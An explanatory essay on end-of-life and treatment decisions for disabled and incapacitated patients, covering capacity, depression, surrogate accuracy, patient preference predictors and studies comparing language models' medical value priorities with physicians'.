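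The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes holds that disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse, though it can do either in combination with other things. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, she argues that we are not justified in diagnosing adaptive preferences in most disabled people who value being disabled. She calls dismissing them a "testimonial injustice," in which listeners give someone's word less credit because of prejudice. She also points out that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss a gay person who says they are happy being gay.

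Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, makes the dispute easier to judge by distinguishing three claims that a disabled person might make:

- I value my life as a disabled person.
- My disability does not make me worse off.
- Disabled people in general are no worse off than other people.

Experience is excellent evidence for the first claim. It is weaker evidence for the second, because someone who has been blind from birth has never seen. The third covers millions of people with very different conditions, some of whom say they hate theirs. A patient who wants a ventilator needs only the first claim. Even if Barnes is wrong about disability in general, a doctor would have no good reason to doubt a patient who says "my life is worth living."

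The evidence on why the ratings differ supports parts of both positions. Healthy people overlook what stays the same and underestimate how well others adapt. Patients may also use rating scales differently, so that "very good" means "very good for somebody in my condition," but research summarized in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* suggests that this can't be the main explanation.

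Most patients who adapt to illness acknowledge what they have lost, so they don't seem to be simply deceiving themselves. In a study by Coast, Bailey and Orlando, people approaching the end of life had adapted to their symptoms, but most were fully aware of the health and abilities they had lost. Patients can also be happy and still want a cure. *Thinking about it*, a study of how people value health, notes that many would give up a large part of their life expectancy to be rid of conditions to which they seem to have adapted.

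But adaptation is often incomplete. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites earlier findings that some people's well-being declines for a long time after they become disabled. Patients' hope can also be based on a mistaken belief about their condition. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a study of patients on ventilators, describes a survey in which only 25.1% of people with spinal cord injuries agreed that the injury was likely to be permanent. Nearly 87% hoped for full recovery, and those who did tended to be more satisfied with life. This is a reason to check what patients understand about their future, but it doesn't justify ignoring how they feel now.

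How the adaptation came about also matters. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* (Menzel et al., 2002) separates its different elements. A woman who learns to paint with her mouth has made her life better, and nobody should discount her rating, but a man who has forgotten what it was like to sleep without pain may rate his nights too highly. *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (Stramondo, 2021) argues that neither main account of adaptive preference would support a blanket claim that disabled people's ratings are distorted. Someone who suspects distortion therefore needs evidence about the particular patient.

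Begon argues that a preference may be a poor guide to what society owes a person without being a poor guide to that person's own interests. Suppose a man hasn't left his apartment for a year because he has no suitable wheelchair, but says he is content and wants to live. An AI advisor should believe that he wants to live, but it should not treat his contentment as a reason to refuse him the wheelchair.

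### When a patient with good prospects doesn't want to live

In 2015, an English court considered the case of a 50-year-old woman, known as C, whose kidneys had failed after she took an overdose. Doctors expected her to survive with dialysis and thought her kidneys would probably recover. She refused dialysis, saying that she had lost her "sparkle" and did not want the life that lay ahead. The judge ruled that the hospital had not shown that she lacked the capacity to decide. She died soon afterwards. Any survival score would have correctly rated her chances as good and therefore supported treatment.

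If a doctor should believe a paralyzed patient who values their life, then for consistency the doctor should also believe C, up to a point. But there is good reason to check a refusal of treatment carefully, because a patient who dies after refusing can't change their mind later, as one who accepts can. Disabled patients' refusals should get the same checks, since staff may be too quick to see them as understandable.

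**Capacity.** Clinicians usually check whether the patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to their own case, reason about the options and communicate a choice. Capacity concerns one decision at one time, so a patient may be able to refuse a feeding tube in the morning and be too confused to discuss surgery that night. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors must not conclude that someone lacks capacity just because the decision is unwise. An AI advisor should not judge capacity, but it can alert a clinician when a patient's reasons don't match their prognosis. For example, if a patient with a 95% chance of recovery refuses antibiotics because "I'm dying anyway", someone needs to find out whether the patient knows how likely recovery is.

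**Depression.** Treatable depression can make a good future seem impossible. In a 1995 study, Harvey Chochinov and colleagues interviewed 200 terminally ill patients, 17 of whom had a serious and persistent wish to die. About 59% of those 17 had a depressive illness, compared with 8% of the others. Depression is therefore worth looking for, but it did not explain every case. Many depressed people can also still make their own decisions. In a 1994 study, Linda Ganzini and colleagues found that most older inpatients wanted about as much life-sustaining treatment after recovering from depression as they had while depressed. Those who had been most severely depressed or hopeless were the most likely to want more. Clinicians can also overestimate depression, as hospital staff consistently did with spinal cord injury patients in a 1990 study listed by the Independent Living Institute.

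**Unmet needs.** Sometimes a patient who says "I can't live like this" is objecting to something that other people could change. Among Bruno and colleagues' locked-in patients, unhappiness was associated with anxiety and with dissatisfaction with recreation and getting around in the community. In a later study, *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told clinical staff. Larry McAfee, an American paralyzed in a motorcycle accident, spent years in institutions before going to court for the right to turn off his ventilator. Georgia's Supreme Court upheld that right in 1989. With help from disability advocates, he then moved into the community and decided to live.

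**Stability.** Two weeks later, Chochinov's team was able to re-interview six of the patients who had wanted to die, and the wish had weakened in four of them. In a 1999 study of cancer patients receiving palliative care, the team measured the will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. The largest change within any 12 hours averaged about 33 points, and the largest within 30 days about 68. The patients in both studies were dying, so the figures may not apply to someone like C, but they are a strong reason not to act on how a patient feels on a single bad afternoon. Wishes to continue treatment also change. Of 23 locked-in patients who wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still wanted it six years later, and the one person in the follow-up who had wanted euthanasia no longer did.

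Bruno and colleagues propose a moratorium on requests to die from people who have recently become locked in, because their well-being may take as long as a year to settle. A moratorium is reasonable for euthanasia, which requires a doctor to act, but it can't be compulsory for refusing treatment, because a patient with capacity has the right to refuse at any time. Doctors can tell the patient that many people feel differently after a year, fix whatever problems they can, and offer to continue treatment for an agreed period, promising to stop if the patient still wants that. When a patient's capacity is in real doubt and there is no time to settle it, doctors usually treat first, unless the patient made a valid refusal in advance.

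An AI advisor should not override a refusal because the patient's prospects are excellent, or take "life isn't worth living" as a request for less treatment. In either case, a person should talk with the patient.

### How to ask

A clinician should ask every seriously ill patient the same questions, disabled or not. Iezzoni and colleagues object to asking disabled patients to prove that their lives are good when nobody asks this of other patients. The clinician should explain at the start that the purpose is to learn what the patient wants. Some patients will have good reason to doubt that this is the purpose. *'I Am Not The Doctor For You'* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022) reports that some physicians in focus groups admitted trying to discharge disabled people from their practices.

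These questions cover most of what an advisor needs:

- What have doctors told you about your illness, and what do you expect to happen?
- What matters most to you in your life now?
- What would you be willing to go through to live longer, and for how long?
- Is there anything you would refuse, even if you might die without it?
- What makes your days harder that we might be able to change?
- What might make you change your mind?

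Asking "How would you rate your quality of life?" tells a doctor what the patient enjoys but not what they would put up with. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralyzing disease ALS, reports that people answer such questions by describing the good things they still experience, and treat their disability as a given. Constant pain, fatigue and trouble communicating can spoil good experiences directly, so a clinician should ask about each by name.

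The best time to ask is before a crisis, while the patient is awake and not in severe pain. Clinicians should ask again when the prognosis changes, before a major treatment starts, when an agreed trial of treatment ends, and after treating pain or depression. Someone who has just become disabled needs several conversations over the first year. Asking again because of changes in the patient's care, rather than because the last answer was unwelcome, is less likely to become the kind of pressure that HHS's rules forbid. Patients should also be able to say "don't raise this again unless I do."

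People who don't speak may need a letter board, an eye-tracking device, an interpreter or more time. Staff should first check that the patient has their glasses and hearing aids, and that any device is charged and within reach. If the patient answers with a blink or a finger, the clinician can test the signal with yes-or-no questions whose answers are known, including some where the answer is no. A patient answering at random would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting five right in a row. The clinician should then ask important questions both ways, such as "Do you want the ventilator?" and later "Do you want us to leave it off?"

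The Arc (2023), a US organization for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, told HHS that some medical staff refuse to let a support person accompany the patient and don't know how to talk with someone who uses a communication device. It asked for plain-language explanations of treatment and consent. A support person can help a great deal but should not answer for the patient. In "facilitated communication," a helper supports the patient's hand while they type, and controlled tests have repeatedly shown that the helper is producing the words, often without realizing it. A helper should therefore hold the communication board rather than the patient's hand. The patient should also have some time alone with the clinician, or with the clinician and an independent interpreter, in case a relative is pressuring them.

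Pressure can come from the hospital too. The Arc described hospitals that required people with certain disabilities to have a do-not-resuscitate order during the pandemic. The person asking should not be responsible for freeing beds, and should not mention shortages or costs. They should describe life with treatment as fully as dying without it. For a newly paralyzed patient, a conversation with somebody who has lived with the same injury for years may be more informative than another doctor's opinion. Doctors have to rely largely on the patient's account because, as *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury* notes, they have few guidelines for this decision.

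### Recording the answer

A single score out of ten would hide how a patient's willingness to accept treatment depends on what the treatment involves, though software could use it easily. If a patient's willingness to go on a ventilator for two weeks is 9 and their willingness to stay on one for life is 1, the average of 5 misstates both. The table shows a better record for the woman with cerebral palsy who doesn't speak and has pneumonia.

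| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| How she answered | By letter board, with her sister holding it; the nurse tested her yes and no signals |
| When, and in what state | March 3, alert, before any sedation |
| What she understood | She will probably survive, but may need a ventilator for about two weeks |
| Her own words | "I like my life. I have a book to finish." |
| Accepts | Intensive care, and a ventilator for up to three weeks |
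| Refuses | A permanent breathing tube, if it would stop her using her board |
| Undecided | Resuscitation; she wants to talk to her sister first |
| Problems to fix | Hip pain at night; staff keep moving the board out of reach |
| Ask again | After ten days on a ventilator, or whenever she wishes |

For each treatment, the software should distinguish "accepts," "accepts with conditions," "refuses," "undecided" and "not asked." It must never treat an empty field as a refusal or apply a refusal of one treatment to others. If a language model writes the summary, the record should keep the patient's original words beside it, and the patient should check its accuracy. The patient also needs a simple way to change an entry, and old versions should carry their dates so that nobody acts on one by mistake.

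Not everyone needs to see the patient's whole account. A triage officer has to know that the woman accepts a ventilator for three weeks, but not that she likes her life. If patients learn that such remarks affect their place in line, they will start to argue that their lives are worth saving instead of describing them.

### Using a mortality prediction to start the conversation

Many seriously ill patients never have this conversation, partly because doctors put it off. Christopher Manz and colleagues tested a remedy in a randomized trial, published in 2020, of 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics in a Pennsylvania health system. A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Each week, clinicians received an email comparing their record of conversations with their colleagues', and a list of up to six patients with a risk of at least 10%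 who had appointments the following week. They also received a text message on the day of the appointment, and could opt out of the reminder for any patient. The clinics switched from their usual practice to the prompts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare visits with and without them.

Clinicians recorded a conversation about the patient's goals and wishes at 3.6% of high-risk patients' visits without the prompts and 15.2% with them. Across all patients, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. Even with the prompts, about 85% of high-risk visits had no recorded conversation, though some of those patients may have had one at another visit. The trial tested the whole package, so its results can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the reminders and the comparison with colleagues.

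The effect lasted in a longer follow-up of 20,506 patients, published in 2023. The rate at high-risk visits was 13.5% with the prompts and 3.4% without. Among patients who died, the share who had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospice enrollment, hospital deaths and intensive care near the end of life showed no detectable change.

Chemotherapy seldom helps in the last two weeks of life, so giving less of it then is often an improvement. But the reduction is a success only if the patients wanted less, and these outcomes don't show whether they did. A hospital that judged the prompts by how much treatment they prevented would encourage the pressure that disability groups fear. It would do better to ask patients a few weeks after the conversation whether they welcomed it and whether their care matches what they said.

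This is nonetheless one of the safest uses of a mortality model, because a wrong prediction usually does little harm. A patient at the 10% threshold has a 90% chance of being alive in six months, so most patients near it will have the conversation earlier than they needed to. Missing a patient does more harm if doctors take the lack of a prompt to mean they needn't ask. Hospitals should let patients and nurses request the conversation too, and check whether patients who don't speak are having it as often as everyone else.

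## Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

A patient who can't talk may still be able to decide. The woman with cerebral palsy can answer with her letter board, so nobody should answer for her. But if sedation or a brain injury leaves her unable to follow the question, other people have to choose, usually by applying three standards in order. They first follow the patient's known wishes, such as written instructions. If those don't settle the matter, a surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call *substituted judgment*. If nobody can tell, the surrogate and the doctors choose whatever seems best for the patient.

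If a man in a coma needs dialysis, substituted judgment requires his daughter to consider whether he would have accepted it, even if she would refuse it herself. Many surrogates don't decide this way. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

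Most US states have a standard list of relatives who can act as surrogates. Michigan and some other states don't, according to the University of Michigan's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*, so people there have more reason to name a surrogate in advance.

### Why advance directives often don't settle the case

An advance directive states which treatments a person would accept or refuse, or who should decide for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write one, and that existing directives often don't cover what happens. Suppose a man's directive refuses "life support if I am dying," and he now has pneumonia and a 50% chance of recovering after a month on a ventilator. He may have been thinking of a permanent coma, or he may have dreaded ventilators, and the wording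 doesn't show which.

Even a clear instruction can be based on a mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues warn that people's wishes about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, may depend on false beliefs about how many patients survive it. The orders in patients' records can also differ from their stated preferences. In one study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, the two agreed only 30.2% of the time.

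### How often surrogates are right

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking a patient what they would want in an imagined crisis and separately asking the surrogate to guess the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives assigned by law. Several other studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

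Later results are similar on average but vary widely. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from one trial with only 14 pairs. Every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia guessed correctly, compared with 33% of those who only heard a description.

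It is less clear whether talking beforehand helps. The 2006 review found no benefit, but in a 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research suggesting that such discussions mainly reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know.

Surrogates can also misjudge a patient's life, as doctors do. In another study that Clayton and colleagues cover, surrogates made more mistakes when they and the patient rated quality of life differently. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, October 2026) reported new evidence that surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seem to influence what they recommend.

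Surrogates can also have a high accuracy rate despite guessing poorly. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs that shares its main title with the 2006 review, tested predictions about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so assuming that everyone did would have been right 97.5% of the time.

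Nearly all these figures measure agreement with answers to hypothetical questions. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this method to *The Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which spouses guess each other's answers, and argues that the method misses how surrogates decide in practice.

### Predicting from what similar people chose

If surrogates wrongly predict what patients want about a third of the time, a computer might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule that used no information about the patient except the prognosis. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. Where a scenario gave no figures, the researchers counted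 the rule as predicting refusal if the description was gloomy. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, health and values, and ask what treatment they would want in various imagined situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost the ability to decide, staff would enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate the probability that the patient would want the treatment.

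Shalowitz and colleagues gave the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They wrote that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this would be strong evidence that he would refuse too. But one in ten of those men would want the antibiotics, and the calculation doesn't show whether he is one of them.

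A method of predicting patients' wishes can be accurate on average and still do badly for people whose wishes are unusual. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose the other 25% would. The table compares a predictor that assumes everyone agrees with the majority with surrogates who are right 68% of the time, whichever choice the patient would have made.

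| Result for 100 patients | Majority predictor | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 75 | 68 |
| Patients treated against their wishes | 0 | 24 |
| Patients denied treatment they wanted | 25 | 8 |

The predictor is more accurate, but using it denies wanted treatment to three times as many people. A hospital could require more certainty before withholding treatment than before giving it. If wrongly letting someone die is nine times as bad as wrongly treating them, doctors should treat whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the patient wants it. Because the predictor can't tell these 100 patients apart, all of them would then get treatment, 75 against their wishes. Changing the threshold would only change which patients suffer from the mistakes.

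A predictor can thus bring back a population metric and present it as the patient's own choice. The 2007 rule came from surveys of which health states the American public finds acceptable, much like the surveys behind health-state weights, but a QALY is at least openly a public valuation. A hospital could remove quality weights from its triage software, add a predictor, and again give less treatment to people whose lives the public rates poorly. This might also look lawful, since hospitals don't have to treat patients who refuse, but these patients would only have been predicted to refuse.

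Disabled patients face the greatest risk, because most people in a general survey would only be imagining their condition. A predictor trained on answers like those of the emergency staff in Gerhart and colleagues' study would be wrong about many people who have lived with a spinal cord injury for years.

### Training a model on one person's words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed using the patient's own words instead of averages. Ideally, the patient would first decide which material the system may use, such as emails, blog posts, social media, health records and recorded conversations with doctors. The patient could also answer questions about imagined treatments, or make a series of choices between, say, a longer life and less pain. If there is too little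 material, relatives could describe the patient's views.

Developers would then *fine-tune* a large language model, which means training an existing model further on this smaller collection of text. They could train it more times on medical questionnaires than on shopping history, so that the questionnaires have more influence. When a decision arises, a clinician would describe the situation to the model and ask what the patient would want. The model should predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to decide (for instance, how much say the family should have), and how strong and certain these preferences are.

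Testing the prediction is the hardest step, because nobody can ask the patient. Developers can ask healthy volunteers about imagined situations and check whether the model or a relative predicts their answers better. They can also recruit people who are likely to lose capacity soon, record their wishes, and ask again if they recover. But recovery may change what people want, and those who recover are not typical. Some locked-in patients changed their minds about resuscitation over the years, so even a person's own earlier answer is an imperfect guide to what they want now.

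Data from real decisions have a more serious gap. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, to predict patients' preferences from injury severity, medical history, past choices and demographics. Its developer, Ahmad, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right. Suppose a model predicts that 50 patients would refuse treatment, but ten of them would have wanted it. If doctors follow the model and all 50 die, nobody will discover the ten mistakes. Ahmad eventually aims to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates already are.

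### What the tests measured

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues published the first working predictor based on machine learning. Starke and Jox had earlier criticized the personalized proposal. The team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build three models that predict whether a person would want CPR if their heart stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and the third added more about the person's preferences. The team repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

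The 70.6% result is respectable for a first attempt, but it measures agreement with survey answers rather than with choices in a real emergency. Meier and colleagues based their warning about false beliefs on the Swiss part of the same survey, so a model could correctly predict an answer that the person would have changed after learning the facts. A buyer should also compare 70.6% with the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer. If 65% of participants wanted CPR, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

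Language models have had similar success with other treatment choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients based on real cancer patients' answers and found it was about 70% accurate. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then stopped improving. These choices were hypothetical too, and none of the synthetic patients was in intensive care.

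The highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, comes from NUS Medicine's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which gives no sample size. Thirteen agreements out of 15 would produce the same percentage, and with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

The same page cites a study of ACPAgent, a prototype stand-in for patients. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, 15 people trained it in four workshops and judged whether they would trust it to speak for them. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) reproduces its instructions, which require the model to consider the person's goals and how they would trade longer life against pain and cost. The model must then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the person would choose CPR "no matter what." This leaves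 out the conditions that matter most to many patients. For example, neither answer is correct for someone who would accept CPR today but not after a severe stroke.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a different experiment as encouraging for the proposal. Researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a language-model simulation of each person. The simulations answered a general social survey with about 85% accuracy, which Earp and colleagues say would be much better than most surrogates. But that figure is the simulations' raw accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations matched only 0.85 × 80% = 68%, no better than surrogates in the 2006 review. The survey questions also differed from those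 the surrogates answered, so neither 85% nor 68% shows how well a simulation would predict a decision about life support.

### Objections and replies

Some philosophers object that respecting a patient means using the patient's own reasons, so a prediction from age or religion is the wrong kind of evidence even when it is correct. Earp and colleagues reply that a personalized model avoids much of this problem, and that we accept a relative's memory of what the patient said without requiring the relative to fully understand the patient's reasons. The second point is fair, but the first depends on whether the model uses the personal material. Starke and Jox worry that it could instead reproduce the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can test for. A good test would report accuracy separately for people who disagree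 with the majority, since a model that had learned nothing about individual patients could still do well on everyone else.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient has left relevant evidence, people can use it directly, and if not, the model has little to learn from. But the evidence may be buried in thousands of messages that no family could read in time. Earp and colleagues imagine a model finding an email in which a man named John, upset that a friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to live like that. Finding such an email is a good use for a language model, but the email is more valuable than the model's prediction because the family can check that it exists, see how old it is and judge whether he meant it.

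John wrote the email before his own stroke, and people's wishes often change after they become disabled. Earp and colleagues answer that advance directives and relatives' memories also go out of date, and that a model could use material from recent weeks. But for someone who became disabled yesterday, even the most recent material predates the injury. A trial of treatment, with a date to reconsider it, gives the patient a chance to recover enough to say what they want.

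Supporters also have to decide what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues now say it should follow a patient's deeper values, not every choice the patient would make. If a woman would refuse a drug only because she is terrified of needles, the model shouldn't predict refusal. That is sensible here, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because in those figures a prediction counts as correct when it matches what people say they would choose. Someone must also decide which of a patient's refusals to disregard.

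Families may find it hard to disagree with a numerical prediction. In Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues warn that if predictors work well, surrogates and clinicians might be morally or even legally obliged to follow them. Earp and colleagues reply that using a predictor should be optional and that families already have to justify their views when doctors disagree. They add that a prediction could relieve a relative who would otherwise feel solely responsible. It could also expose a relative who is following their own wishes or financial interests.

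People who have been surrogates seem interested in preference predictors but wary of them. Of 26 interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the tools would be biased against minorities. Patients may have different priorities. Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper cites evidence that only 21.8% still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what they want. The best way to settle this for a particular patient is to ask them in advance who should decide and whether a predictor may help.

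Other critics would spend the money on better advance directives. Earp and colleagues point to decades of disappointing efforts to improve them, and to a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' wishes. They also suggest using the model to draft a directive while the patient can still correct and approve it. This is probably the most promising use, because nobody can check the model's guess once the patient can no longer speak.

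### When a prediction can help a surrogate

Staff should use a prediction only after they have tried to communicate with the patient and looked for any wishes that already settle the question. The patient should have agreed to its use in advance or, failing that, the surrogate should agree. Each kind of private data should require separate permission. If there is no time for this, doctors should normally start treatment and continue the discussion afterwards.

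The surrogate should give their own view, with reasons, before seeing the prediction. The tool should then show a probability instead of a verdict, the dated passages or survey groups behind it, and how accurate the tool has been for people with the patient's disability. If the surrogate has no idea what the patient would want and the tool finds a relevant letter, the letter may well decide the matter. If the tool finds only that 70% of people of the same age and religion would refuse, the surrogate has learned very little about this patient. When there is no surrogate, a prediction can inform the doctors or the court, but someone should still be responsible for the decision. Triage committees and insurers should not see the prediction, because they could use a predicted refusal to free a bed or save money.

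Several signs suggest that the tool has begun to replace the surrogate:

- The record says "patient would refuse" without mentioning that software predicted it.
- Staff write the treatment order before they call the family.
- Surrogates have to explain why they disagree with the prediction, but not why they agree.
- Surrogates often differ from the tool in their first answers and almost never in their final decisions.
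- Conversations with families become shorter, or stop once the prediction arrives.
- Nobody checks whether the patient has recovered enough to answer.

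## Finding out which values an AI advisor already has

A hospital that uses a language model as an AI advisor gets whatever priorities the model picked up in training. Asking the model about its values is a poor way to discover them, because models, like doctors, often make choices that don't fit the principles they state. Researchers instead give the model cases in which two treatments are both medically reasonable, and use its recommendations to infer its value profile, which is the relative weight it gives to autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), benefit, avoiding harm, and justice (fairness across patients).

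### Inferring a value profile from choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a test of this kind called VALUEPRISM. It has 50 cases, each with two recommendations that can't both be followed. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want everything continued, but several clinicians think the procedures are doing too much harm. The choice is between further intensive care and comfort care. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited about half of the rest.

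The researchers labeled each recommendation as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or leaving it unaffected (0). Subtracting the second recommendation's label from the first's gives a difference, Δ, of between −2 and 2 for each value. They then looked for the four weights, *w*, that best explained a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases:

log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = *w*(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + *w*(benefit) × Δ(benefit) + *w*(harm) × Δ(harm) + *w*(justice) × Δ(justice)

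Each value shifts the decision toward the recommendation that serves it better, and a larger weight shifts it more. At log-odds of 0, the advisor has a 50% chance of choosing each recommendation.

A second formula turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Each value's share is *e*^(*w*/0.262) divided by the sum of that quantity for all four values. The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known values of 500 simulated decision-makers.

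Suppose a man recovering from pneumonia wants to go home today, but would probably recover better in the hospital. Sending him home promotes autonomy and violates benefit, and keeping him does the reverse. Subtracting the scores for keeping him from the scores for sending him home gives 2 for autonomy, −2 for benefit and 0 for the other values, so the log-odds of sending him home are twice the autonomy weight minus twice the benefit weight.

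Chandak and colleagues also put the cases to 25 US physicians. In their pooled answers, autonomy had a 43.7% share and benefit had 28.6%. These shares imply that the autonomy weight exceeds the benefit weight by 0.262 × ln(43.7 ÷ 28.6) = 0.11. The log-odds are twice that, 0.22, which is a 56% chance of sending the man home. For GPT-5.2, the shares were 6.1% and 67.6%, which give a difference of −0.63, log-odds of −1.26, and a 22% chance.

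The shares are easy to misread. Autonomy's share was seven times as large for the physicians as for GPT-5.2, but in this case the physicians would side with the patient only about two and a half times as often. The 22% means that GPT-5.2 would side with the patient in about a fifth of many cases with the same labels, not that it would give a different answer about this man one time in five.

### How the models compared with physicians

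In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave each of the 50 cases to 12 models ten times. In 24 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about 80% of cases, and its answers varied no more in the cases that divided the physicians. Dropping the instruction to pick one recommendation made little difference.

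Different doctors may give different advice, and a second opinion can reveal the disagreement, but patients who consult the same model will nearly all get the same advice. They may not notice this, because the models' written explanations usually included values on both sides before recommending one.

The table shows some of the profiles.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Benefit | Avoiding harm | Justice |
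|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

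That result is less reassuring than it sounds because the comparison uses the whole profile, and the physicians' own profiles varied widely, partly because each rests on only 50 answers. All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than any of the 25 physicians, the lowest of whom gave it 16.7%. Under a second statistical method, which allowed for the limited data on each physician, eight models also had at least an 88% probability of being outside the physicians' range.

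The researchers also checked whether three models were responding to the content of a case or only to its wording. Running the original cases again changed 3% of answers, and rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9%. Reversing those sentences, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to content, but most answers stayed the same after a reversal. Sometimes that is right, because other considerations should decide the case. The 23% covers all four values, so it doesn't show how often a model changes its advice when only the patient's wishes change.

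The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centers, and doctors elsewhere may have different priorities. Each case also forced a choice between two recommendations, whereas a doctor seeing a patient could ask another question or suggest a compromise.

The labels are a bigger problem. When eight physicians relabeled the cases, they agreed with one another only 59% of the time, mostly because they differed over whether a recommendation affected a value at all. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, though the ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. We can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-5.2 chose differently from these physicians, but less confident about exactly which values explain the difference.

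### Rare diseases, and whether the two studies agree

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases and told them to answer each with a single letter. In one case, a woman whose legs are growing stiff and weak wants an experimental gene therapy. It has a small chance of helping her walk, but it has seriously and permanently harmed nearly as many patients as it has helped.

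Every model chose justice more often than any other value. When one of the two options served justice, the models took it 57% to 70% of the time. Justice can mean treating the neediest first, helping people who have had poor access to care, doing the most good overall, or giving everyone an equal share of resources. The models' choices most often matched equal shares, though the number of matches also depends on how many cases offered each kind of justice. Equal shares can count heavily against a patient whose drug costs $2 million a year, even if nobody needs treatment more.

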